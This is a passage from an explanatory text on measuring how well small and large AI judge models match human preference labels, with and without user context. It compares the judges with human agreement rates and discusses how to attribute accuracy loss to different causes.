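Finally, several people judge a sample of the pairs with the same information as the models. Suppose they agree with the labels 64% of the time without context and 87% with it. The larger judge is then close to human performance in both conditions, and the 3B judge is 13 points behind with context. If people had agreed with the labels only 75% of the time with context, the 3B judge's 74% would look good, and the developer should examine the labels before training the judge further. But human agreement isn't a strict limit. In Zheng and colleagues' early study, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another.

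How much of the accuracy loss is attributed to each cause depends on the order in which changes are made. The larger judge, for example, gains either three or ten points depending on that order. A developer should therefore report accuracy for each combination tested instead of dividing the lost points among the causes.

Ryan and colleagues' PRISM results allow part of this diagnosis for a real 3B judge. Adding a persona and using a larger model each helped little, but a scalar model trained on other choices from the same source did far better, so the choices were more predictable than those small gains suggested. When neither context nor size helps, a developer should try training on similar users' choices before attributing the errors to the labels.
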